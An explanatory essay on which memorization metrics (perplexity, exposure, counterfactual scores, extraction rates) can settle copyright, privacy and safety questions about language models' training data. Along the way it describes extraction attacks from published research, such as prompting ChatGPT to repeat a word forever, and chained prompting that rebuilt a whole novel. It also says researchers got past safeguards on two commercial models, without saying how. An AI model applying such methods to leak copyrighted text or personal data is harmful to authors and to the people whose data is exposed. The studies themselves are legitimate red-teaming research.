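# Which memorization metric should decide legal and safety questions about training data

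## What it means for a model to memorize, and who needs to know

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that collection well. Most of what the weights retain is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual structure of a news story, but some of it is specific. When the weights encode a passage closely enough that someone could extract it, researchers say that the model has memorized the passage.

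Judges in copyright cases, privacy regulators, and developers who worry about what their models could teach a would-be poisoner all need to know how much a model has memorized. Researchers measure this in four main ways. Extraction rates measure how much training text a model reproduces when someone prompts for it. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, on average, under the model's predictions. Membership inference tests statistically whether a given text was in the training data. The fourth kind of measure detects non-literal copying, in which plot, characters or phrasing survive changes in wording. These measures can give opposite answers about the same model, so the choice among them can decide a case.

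### Tokens, predictions and the probability of a text

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) puts 50 tokens at roughly 37 English words. Given any string of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) illustrates this by giving the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. At each step one token has a very high probability, and choosing that token every time produces the opening of the first Harry Potter novel.

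The model outputs only a list of probabilities for the next token. A separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks a token from the list. The program then adds that token to the prompt and computes the next list. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so, hardware quirks aside, the same prompt always gives the same text. Commercial products usually sample instead, drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities. "Harry" may then be followed by "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next, even though the weights are the same.

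To check whether a model has memorized a passage, researchers usually split the passage into a prefix and a suffix, prompt the model with the prefix, and see whether it produces the suffix. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, which splits 100 tokens of known training text into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.

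The probability that the model, given the prefix, produces exactly that suffix is the suffix's generation probability. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, write it as a product:

P(suffix | prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first suffix token given the prefix, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the prefix and the first token, and so on. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a generation probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can feed in the true text and read off the probability of each token, without running the model thousands of times.

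If each of 50 tokens has an even chance, the whole suffix has a generation probability of about one in 1.1 quadrillion. That is still vastly higher than the average for strings of that length, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ of them. But most of those strings are gibberish, so this comparison exaggerates how unusual the probability is. The tests that settle whether a probability is *unusually* high all depend on comparing it with the probabilities of other sensible prose that was not in the model's training data.

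### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation, reconstruction

Lawyers and engineers have tended to use "memorization", "reconstruction", "regurgitation" and "extraction" interchangeably. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) distinguishes them for a legal audience. Under its definitions, a model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Reconstruction can be by any means, not only prompting. Regurgitation happens when the model generates the near-exact copy in response to a prompt, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction is regurgitation that the user deliberately prompted for.

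Every extraction is therefore a regurgitation, and every regurgitation shows that the model had memorized the text. But a model can memorize text it never regurgitates, and not every regurgitation is an extraction. Memorization happens during training and is a fact about the weights, while regurgitation and extraction happen when somebody uses the model.

Two examples from the same essay show what does not count as memorization. In the first, an image generator drew Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is recognizable and the picture may well raise a copyright problem, but no training image showed that scene, so the picture is not evidence of memorization. In the second, the authors put the opening monologue of a *Star Trek* series in the prompt and told ChatGPT to repeat it, which it did. It did equally well with a parody they had just made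 up, which began "Spice... The final seasoning", so repeating text from the prompt is not evidence that the model's weights contain it.

One objection to claims of memorization is that the prompt is always responsible for the matching text. OpenAI argued something close to this after *The New York Times* sued it in December 2023 over GPT-4 outputs that matched *Times* articles for hundreds of words. The economist Tyler Cowen made the argument as a joke, saying that a toothpick also contains today's lead article if you measure its length precisely enough and translate the number into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the toothpick can yield any text, because the measuring instructions already contain it. A model, however, continues some articles word for word and fails on others, and the continuation consists of words the user did not type. This reply seems decisive for long continuations.

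*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful objection. It points out that people who run extraction attacks supply knowledge of their own. Researchers got passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of a model by prompting it with text from the novel. The paper also argues that information can be present without amounting to a copy. An encrypted PDF contains all the information in the original file, but if nobody holds the key, it is arguably not a copy. Haviv and colleagues agree with Cooper and Grimmelmann that weights encode information about the training data, but they deny that this settles any legal question. In particular, they reject Cooper and Grimmelmann's further claim that a memorizing model is a "copy" under copyright law. Here, "memorization" means only that a text is in the weights, which leaves the legal question open.

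Researchers also define memorization in different ways, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten definitions. Some require the model to produce the exact suffix when given the true prefix. Others require it to produce the text from a prompt that someone could write without having seen the training data, which is a harder test to pass. Counterfactual memorization measures how much the model's predictions for a text would change if the developer had left that text out of training, and computing it directly requires training more models. A model can score high on one of these and low on another, so the claim that it "memorizes 1% of its data" means little without the definition and procedure used to get the figure.

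### Memorized text that never comes out

A model's weights can contain a text that no user ever sees. The simplest reason is that products add other software around the model, such as a filter that can check generated text against a list of protected works and block matching passages. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which stores complete scans but permanently withholds one snippet on every page and one full page in ten from its public site.

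A model may have memorized text that nobody has found the right prompt to extract. In late 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and began to emit other text, some of it unrelated training data. The team recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200 in fees. ChatGPT's weights had contained those passages before the team found this method.

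A model can also have memorized text that it is very unlikely to output. Cooper and colleagues scored the whole of *The Da Vinci Code* on Llama 3.1 70B and counted a passage as memorized if its generation probability was higher than any the model assigned to the original prose of a later novel by the same author. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. The least likely memorized passages have a generation probability of around 10⁻²¹. To be 95% sure of seeing one of those, a user would need about 3×10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

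A failed extraction proves much less than a successful one. Lemley and Cooper report that a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was enough to make a Llama model produce a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. They tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, and got an invented story in roughly the right voice, with the hero's name correct. The model may not have memorized Kadrey's text, or it may have memorized parts that this procedure does not reach, a possibility that no existing method can rule out.

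### The decisions that depend on measurement

Most research on memorization began as privacy research. Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *What My Privacy Papers (Don't) Have to Say About Copyright and Generative AI*, recalls that he and his colleagues stopped looking after finding about 600 memorized examples in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, because those were enough to show that the model could leak personal information. The 600 was not an estimate of how much GPT-2 had memorized, though people have since cited it in arguments about copyright.

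Demand for memorization measurements has grown since. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright. Cooper says plaintiffs and would-be plaintiffs have approached him about using one contested memorization paper as evidence. In August 2026, the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Authors* (2026) that a group of authors was defending its expert's testimony before a federal judge in California against the other side's request to exclude it. The expert had used a language model to judge whether another model had memorized the authors' works and styles.

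Four decisions turn on measurements of this kind:

- Whether an output infringes copyright. A court must find out whether a particular output takes enough protected expression from a particular work, the requirement that American lawyers call substantial similarity. It must also find out whether the likeness comes from copying, and whether an exception such as fair use excuses it.

- Whether the model is itself a copy. Here the court has to look past the outputs and find out whether the weights hold the work in a form stable enough for somebody to get it back out. It will also want to know how much of the work comes back and how much effort that takes.

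- Whether the model holds personal data. A regulator must find out whether information about an identifiable person sits in the weights, and whether anyone could realistically obtain it. The information may be a phone number only a few tokens long, so the regulator also has to tell a retained fact from a lucky guess.

- Whether the model holds hazardous knowledge. A developer or government tester must find out whether the model can supply information that would help someone cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon. Wording is beside the point, so the tester needs to know whether the content comes across in any phrasing, including phrasings that appear in no training document.

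The harshest remedy depends on whether the model is a copy. If judges decide that a model contains copies of books, plaintiffs could ask for those copies to be destroyed, as The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) explains. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI in such suits, told the magazine he was unsure whether a model "contains" a book or only holds instructions for making one on request.

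### Three passages to measure

The measures disagree, so it helps to run them all on the same text. The three invented passages below are each 50 tokens long. The probabilities are those one model assigns to each token, given everything before it.

| Passage | In the training data? | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | All 50 tokens at 0.9 |
| B | Yes | 45 tokens at 0.9, five at 0.01 |
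| C | No | Geometric mean of 0.3 |

The geometric mean is the value that, raised to the 50th power, equals the product of the 50 token probabilities. Individual tokens in Passage C may therefore have probabilities well above or below 0.3, as in ordinary prose, where a surname is harder to predict than "of the".

Passage B follows the same pattern as A except at five places, where the model puts nearly all its probability on some other token. This could happen if the training data contained a British edition and the test used an American one. Passage C is competent English that the model has never seen, so its probability comes from the general predictability of the language.

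## Perplexity and other scores based on probability

The generation probability of a passage shrinks as the passage gets longer. Passage A, with every token at 0.9, has a generation probability of about 0.005, but a 500-token passage that the model predicted equally well would have one of about 10⁻²³. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities:

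perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing evenly among ten tokens.

Passage A has a perplexity of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and Passage C has a perplexity of 1/0.3, or about 3.33. For Passage B, the 45 well-predicted tokens contribute −4.74 to the sum of logarithms and the other five contribute −23.03. Dividing the total of −27.77 by 50, changing the sign and exponentiating gives a perplexity of about 1.74. B is therefore closer to A than to C, which seems right, since the model predicts nine-tenths of its tokens almost perfectly. But a text in which every token had a probability of 0.57 would also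 have a perplexity of about 1.74, so perplexity does not distinguish the two texts.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

A text can have low perplexity because the model memorized it, because any competent model would guess it, or because it is boilerplate that thousands of web pages repeat. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers generated 200,000 samples from the largest GPT-2 model and sorted them by perplexity. Among the samples with the lowest perplexity were the MIT software license, the user guidelines of a streaming site, the numbers from 1 to 100, and repeated phrases such as "I love you". The researchers inspected 100 of the lowest-perplexity samples and found memorized text in only nine.

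Low perplexity is also a poor sign of extraction in models that predict DNA sequences. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) examined the lowest-perplexity output from each of 27 runs. None met the criterion for an extraction, and 26 failed at least one check for repetition or low complexity. Outputs that matched training sequences had a higher median perplexity than the rest, 1.079 against 1.008.

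The usual remedy is to compare the model with another predictor. Researchers studying GPT-2 used zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Because zlib shrinks repeated phrases drastically, a page of "I love you" drops down the ranking even though GPT-2 predicts it easily. Text that GPT-2 predicts well and zlib compresses badly rises to the top. Ranking samples this way found 59 memorized samples in 100, up from nine with perplexity alone. When the researchers started each sample with a few words of web text, the number rose from 39 to 67. Comparing the largest GPT-2 with the smallest, which has less room to memorize, found 41 without the web text and 58 with it.

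Each baseline has a weakness. zlib does not model English, so it cannot discount a license or news headline that appears all over the web. Comparison with zlib found only one random-looking string, such as an identifier code, while comparison with the small GPT-2 found 13. But a second language model may have trained on the same text and memorized it too, in which case the comparison misses the memorization.

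### Planted secrets and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, got round the lack of a good baseline by planting the text themselves. They inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into a collection of financial news, trained a small model on it, and ranked all one billion nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gave them in that sentence. Their score, exposure, is

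exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

The planted number ranked first among the 10⁹ possible numbers, so its exposure was log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits, the maximum for a nine-digit number. The runner-up differed by one digit and was about 15 times less likely. Jagielski (2023) explains in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that when a model has memorized nothing, the secret lands about halfway down the list on average, which gives an exposure of about 1.

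Random digits are a good control because no number is more natural than another, which is not true of ordinary phrases. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English will assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

Exposure does not measure how likely a model is to output a secret. In the experiment above, the model's most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the secret begins with 2, so greedy decoding would have missed it. The same researchers tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in email. Planting a phrase 10,000 times raised its exposure to only 10, which makes it about a thousand times more likely than a random alternative, and their extraction method still could not recover it.

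*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure on fine-tuned models, which have had further training on a narrower dataset, because it can detect a slight preference for the true secret even when the model never outputs it. The scores depend on the number of candidates, though, so 13 bits is nearly the maximum for a four-digit code but well short of it for a nine-digit number. Exposure suits phone numbers and passwords, which have a fixed format, but a chapter of a novel has no obvious list of equally plausible alternatives to rank it against.

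### Training with and without the text

Counterfactual memorization is the most direct way to separate memorization from good guessing. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) compares models that trained on a text with models that did not. The score is the first group's average accuracy on the text minus the second group's, where accuracy is the share of tokens for which a model's top guess is correct.

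They trained 400 models for each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models trained on any given document and roughly 300 did not. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65, so training on it made a large difference. Template bulletins about new stock options, in which only the company and figures changed, scored about 0.04.

The score is deliberately low for templates, but it can also be low for famous texts. Among documents with near-duplicates, the correlation between the score and the number of duplicates was −0.39. If hundreds of web pages quote a speech, leaving out one page changes almost nothing, so the speech can score near zero even when every model recites it. A copyright owner would care more about the effect of removing every copy, which would require the developer to find them all first. The method is also too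 expensive for frontier models. These models had about 112 million parameters, or weights, and nobody is going to train hundreds of versions of a frontier model to settle a dispute over one book.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a cheaper test that needs only the finished model. A suffix counts as memorized if it passes two thresholds:

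- P(suffix | prefix) > m, so the model is reasonably likely to produce the suffix after its true prefix.
- P(suffix | prefix) / P(suffix) > n, so the suffix is much likelier after its true prefix than after other prefixes.

One test estimates P(suffix) by averaging the suffix's probability over 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. For example, a model may well complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". That name is also common after many other prefixes, so the ratio of P(suffix | prefix) to P(suffix) is small and the test does not count the completion as memorized.

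On the largest Llama and OPT models tested, both openly available, 55–90% of the sequences that passed the first threshold failed the second. The highest figures came from four-token names, many of them politicians, celebrities and countries. Even in a public set of sequences that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed. Across 50 passages, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization.

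The metric corrects for suffixes that are common everywhere, but it handles suffixes that follow logically from their prefix much less well. The numbers from 51 to 100 are very likely after a prefix that counts from 1 to 50 and very unlikely after a random prefix, so the ratio is enormous even though the model is only counting. Tiwari and colleagues set n separately for each model using sequences known to be easy, which helps only if those include sequences of this kind. They say that n does not guarantee a fixed false-positive rate. They tested only base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

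The first threshold, m, also affects the result. It is set at 0.0001 for 50-token suffixes. If we treat the example passages as suffixes, Passage A passes with a generation probability of 0.005, but Passage B fails at about 10⁻¹². The metric would therefore report no memorization in Passage B, even though the model has memorized almost all of it.

### Capacity in bits per parameter

These scores all concern particular texts, but *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a model can memorize in total. It treats memorization as compression. A program that compresses text using a model's predictions needs about −log₂ P bits to store a text of probability P, so Passage A takes about 8 bits. With a model that had never seen A, and predicted it only as well as Passage C, the program would need about 87 bits. The difference, 79 bits, is the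 information the first model holds about A in particular. The same calculation gives about 47 bits for B.

To find the ceiling, the researchers trained small models on strings of random tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried exactly 11 bits. Because the tokens were random, any saving had to come from memorization. As the researchers added data, the total saving rose and then leveled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights at twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

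The bits-per-parameter constant depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data experiment on another family of models and got 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on synthetic facts. Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other datasets, architectures or training methods.

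A rough capacity estimate is enough to show that Llama 3.1 70B cannot contain a verbatim copy of all its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 252 billion bits, or 32 gigabytes. The Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If unseen prose takes about 1.7 bits per token to encode, as Passage C does, the model could store roughly 1% of that data word for word.

The figure reveals almost nothing about how much of a single book the model memorized. A 200,000-token novel would need about 350,000 bits at the same rate, and the model has room for some 700,000 novels of that size. The average over the whole training set is less than 0.02 bits per token, yet the same model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Memorization is very uneven. When Morris and colleagues experimented on real text, the documents with the rarest words were typically the most memorized,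 and one small model recited a Japanese sentence from a mostly English dataset after seeing a single token of it.

### Planting whole passages: the Hubble models

Researchers studying a finished commercial model rarely know how often a text appeared in training. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) controlled this by training pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with extra passages, biographies and test questions inserted. The researchers first removed web documents that already matched these texts, then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies are the control group, so apart from chance, any difference between groups comes from the number of copies.

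The copyright experiments used 1,000-character passages from out-of-copyright books and recent Wikipedia articles. Each passage received two scores. The first was its average log-probability per token, which carries the same information as perplexity. The second was exact match, which tested whether the model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 100 without an error.

The two scores differed in how many copies of a passage were needed to show memorization. With the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with four copies had measurably higher probability than passages with none. Exact match showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. At four copies, training had made the right words more likely, but not likely enough for the model to produce 100 of them in a row. An expert asked whether the model memorizes a text after four exposures could honestly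 answer yes or no, depending on the score. Wei and colleagues conclude that numerical measures are unlikely to be useful on their own in copyright debates.

The number of copies alone does not determine how strong a trace a passage leaves. The same passages left a weaker trace in models trained on 500 billion tokens, and the trace of texts inserted only during the first quarter of training had faded by the end. The probability result shows that four copies raise the average for a group of passages, but it does not identify which ones the model memorized. An author would need to prove that the model memorized their particular passage.

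### What perplexity can contribute to a decision

Computing perplexity requires the probabilities the model assigns to the text. Researchers can get these from models with downloadable weights, but a chatbot that returns only text does not supply them, so an outside party would need the developer's cooperation or a court order. Researchers also need a baseline, because a perplexity of 1.74 can't be interpreted without knowing what comparable unseen text would score. A good baseline uses the matched controls described below, and deciding from that comparison whether a text was in the training data requires a membership test with a known error rate.

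Even with both, the average discards information that most of the decisions depend on. Suppose a model predicts a tenth of a novel as well as Passage A and the rest as well as Passage C. The novel's overall perplexity is 2.99, against 3.33 for a novel the model has not memorized, and plainer prose could produce the same gap. A court asking whether the model holds a copy of the book would want to know about that tenth. A court asking whether an output infringes has to compare the output with the book, and perplexity does not show which words the model produced.

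Personal data is even easier to miss. Suppose a 1,000-token page contains a four-token phone number, and the model's probability for each of those four tokens rises from 0.001 to 0.9. The phone number is now easy to extract, but the page's perplexity has fallen by less than 3%. Exposure would catch the change because it is calculated for the phone number alone. Perplexity is also a poor test for hazardous knowledge because it scores only one wording. A model may assign fairly low probability to the sentences of a laboratory protocol and still be able to explain the procedure in its own words.

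## Verbatim and near-verbatim extraction rates

Extraction tests measure what a model outputs, while perplexity measures how well it predicts a text on average. A page of recovered text is easier to interpret than a perplexity score. But the extraction rate depends on how tokens are sampled, how exact the match has to be and how many attempts are allowed, and changing any of these can turn a failed extraction into a successful one.

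### The standard test

Researchers and developers usually measure extraction by giving the model a 50-token prefix and generating a continuation with greedy decoding. A sequence counts as extracted if the output exactly matches the next 50 tokens. The extraction rate is the share of sequences extracted out of thousands chosen at random. The test needs only one output per sequence, and anyone with the same model can check the result.

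Each true token in passage A has a probability of 0.9, so no other token can be more likely, and greedy decoding reproduces the whole passage. In passage B, greedy decoding fails at the first of the five places where the model gives a different token a higher probability. The test therefore records A as extracted and B as not extracted, although the model predicts nine-tenths of B as well as it predicts A.

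Greedy decoding can also miss text that the model would output quite often. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, 50 tokens of *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation differed slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so the standard test did not count the passage as extracted. But that continuation had a probability of 0.148 and Fitzgerald's exact words had a probability of 0.143, so ordinary sampling would produce the exact passage about one time in seven.

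### Probabilistic extraction and the number of attempts

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed reporting the probability that a model generates the true text, instead of whether greedy decoding reproduces it. Computing this probability takes a single pass over the text, so it needs no more compute than the greedy test. It also gives the expected number of attempts a user would need to extract the text.

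If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, this is close to 3/p. Passage A has a generation probability of about 0.005, so it takes about 580 samples. Passage B has a generation probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹³, so an exact match takes about 3 × 10¹² samples, which is too many to run in practice.

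The figure for A overstates the effort, because greedy decoding produces A immediately. The formula gives the effort for someone who can only sample, such as a chatbot user with no control over decoding. Someone who has downloaded the weights can choose the best decoding procedure.

To report a rate, researchers have to choose the minimum probability at which a suffix counts as extracted. Several recent studies use 0.001. At that probability, a suffix appears once in a thousand attempts on average, and about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of producing it at least once. For a 50-token suffix to reach 0.001, its tokens need a geometric mean probability of about 0.87. These studies also use top-k sampling, which considers only the k most likely tokens at each step (usually 40) and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. A suffix therefore has a probability of exactly zero if any of its tokens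 falls outside the top k.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues argue that a text should count as extractable only if it is both memorized and likely to come out within a stated query budget. In their example, a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage yields 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Allowing up to five edits in each 50-token suffix raises the share to at least 18.7%. No technical fact determines the right budget. A thousand attempts is a lot for one reader but few for a product with millions of users, although those users would also have to enter the right prompts.

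The calculation is harder for diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, point out that the probability of an exact match then depends on the order in which the model fills the blanks, so they average it over several runs. They also found that a model is more likely to reproduce training text exactly when it uses more steps, so an extraction rate means little without the number of steps. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter model recovered an email address over six steps but got it wrong when it filled every blank at once.

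### Allowing for small differences

Exact matching rejects a passage with one missing comma just as it rejects an unrelated passage. Near-verbatim extraction allows a fixed number of differences, usually measured by Hamming or Levenshtein distance. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different tokens. Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other. Levenshtein distance suits prose better because a single inserted token shifts all the later ones, so Hamming distance would count almost every later position as a mismatch. A common tolerance is five edits in a 50-token suffix.

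Suppose we allow five substitutions in Passage B. A sample then succeeds if it gets the other 45 tokens right, whatever it puts in the five difficult places. The chance of that is 0.9⁴⁵, or about 0.009, so about 340 attempts are enough, down from 3 × 10¹². This assumes that the substitutions do not change the probabilities of the other tokens. Each token the model generates depends on the ones before it, so a different spelling of "color" will probably do no harm, but a different verb may lead to a different sentence. If the probabilities do stay the same, greedy decoding succeeds on the first try.

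The total probability of all acceptable variants is much harder to compute than the probability of one exact suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion 50-token strings differ from a given suffix in at most two places. A researcher could instead sample from the model and count the outputs that are close enough, but reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 would take roughly 100,000 samples per sequence.

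Cooper and colleagues found a cheaper method, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. It adapts beam search, a decoding procedure that follows several promising continuations at once:

1. Start from the prefix and list the 40 most likely next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable continuations so far, and extend each of them by its own 40 most likely tokens.
3. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, which leaves up to 800 candidates with known probabilities.
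4. Discard the candidates that differ from the true suffix by more than the tolerance, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The total is a lower bound because the search may have dropped some acceptable variants. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. It works because a continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 can depart from the model's first choice at no more than nine of its 50 tokens. If it departed at ten, each of those tokens would have a probability of at most one half, and their product would already be below 0.001. Memorized passages therefore tend to stay near the top of the model's rankings, which is the part beam search covers.

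For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text. Someone sampling from the model would get a close copy most of the time, even though the standard test recorded a failure.

The choice of test also changes the rate for a whole corpus. On 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the same researchers found these rates:

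| Decoding | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling, with a probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

For the same model and text, the highest rate is more than four times the lowest. The rates stayed close to zero for Wikipedia articles written after the model's training data ended, so lucky guesses alone don't explain the higher rates under the looser tests.

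Allowing small edits can increase extraction even more for larger models. On *The Great Gatsby*, allowing five edits made 1,606 additional sequences extractable from Llama 2 70B, compared with 76 from the 7-billion-parameter version. About 80% of the 1,606 had an exact probability of zero, and their average near-verbatim probability was 0.086. Many of the differences were trivial. In one sequence, the model added a space after a dash, and that version alone had a probability of 0.777. A test that requires exact matches would miss this passage because of the spacing, so its results partly reflect typography.

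### Two hundred books in fourteen open models

All the rates so far are averages over sequences drawn from a corpus or a book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured individual books instead. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 titles from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated as a torrent and ended up in several models' training data. They picked 100 of the titles at random. The other 100 included books by authors who were suing Meta and hand-picked well-known and obscure titles.

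The study sampled 100-token sequences from each book, starting a new one every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping sequences. For each sequence, the study computed the probability that the model would produce the last 50 tokens (the suffix) when given the first 50. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one suffix with a probability of 0.001 or more. The overlap matters because a passage that is hard to extract from one starting point can be easy to extract from another a few words later.

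Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which generally memorized the most, coverage of most titles was below 2%, although many titles were above 10%. Coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96.3%, and that result does not depend on the lenient threshold:

| Minimum probability | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
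|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 75.44% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 43.26% | 0.12% |

Coverage varied just as much between models. At the 1% threshold, Llama 1 65B covered 25.48% of the Harry Potter book, and Pythia 12B, which was also trained on Books3, covered 0.40%. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size covered about 4% and 6%.

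High coverage does not mean that anyone can extract the book from the model. Every suffix in the calculation follows a true prefix from the book, so someone rebuilding the book this way would already need to have about half of the text. They might also have to search through a thousand outputs for a single passage, without knowing which was right.

The near-exact copy of the Harry Potter book mentioned earlier came from a different procedure, which generated the text in one continuous run. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the six tokens "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time, feeding the model's own output back in as the next prompt. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they inserted the next chapter heading each time. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is identical, and most of the differences were in formatting.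 The inserted headings do not weaken the result much, since "CHAPTER THREE" gives the model very little information about what the chapter contains. But the same procedure would not reproduce most of the other books they tested.

An average extraction rate is weak evidence of how much of any one work a model has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of randomly chosen sequences from Books3, and developers facing copyright claims have cited similarly low rates to describe memorization as a rare bug. But if all 200,000 books were the same length, a rate of 0.6% could mean that the model had memorized 0.6% of every book, or that it had memorized 1,200 books completely and nothing from the others. The actual pattern is closer to the second, since the same model had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Authors who want to know whether a model has memorized their book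 have to test that book on that model.

### Thirteen books in four commercial models

Commercial systems do not reveal these probabilities, so Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, in *Extracting books from production language models*, had to rely on the text the systems returned. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on 13 books. Eleven were under copyright in the United States, and most were books that Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized, so the sample favors books that were likely to be extractable.

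For each book, the researchers gave the system a short snippet from the opening and told it to continue word for word. If the reply roughly matched the true text, they kept asking it to go on, without giving it any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked directly, but the researchers had to circumvent safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

Counting edits in 50-token suffixes would not work for outputs of this length, which might match a book for ten pages, diverge for two and then match it again. Ahmed and colleagues used a measure they call near-verbatim recall. Their software finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards any with fewer than 100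 matching words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words left, divided by the number of words in the book.

The rule excludes isolated 99-word quotations and words that differ inside a block, and it may exclude a chapter that the model reproduces out of order. The score will therefore usually understate how much of the book the model reproduced, but a high score is hard to get by accident.

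| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *1984* | *The Hobbit* | *The Hunger Games* | *Beloved* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.3% | 95.5% | 70.2% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 5.9% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Grok 3 | 69.0% | 9.6% | 7.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
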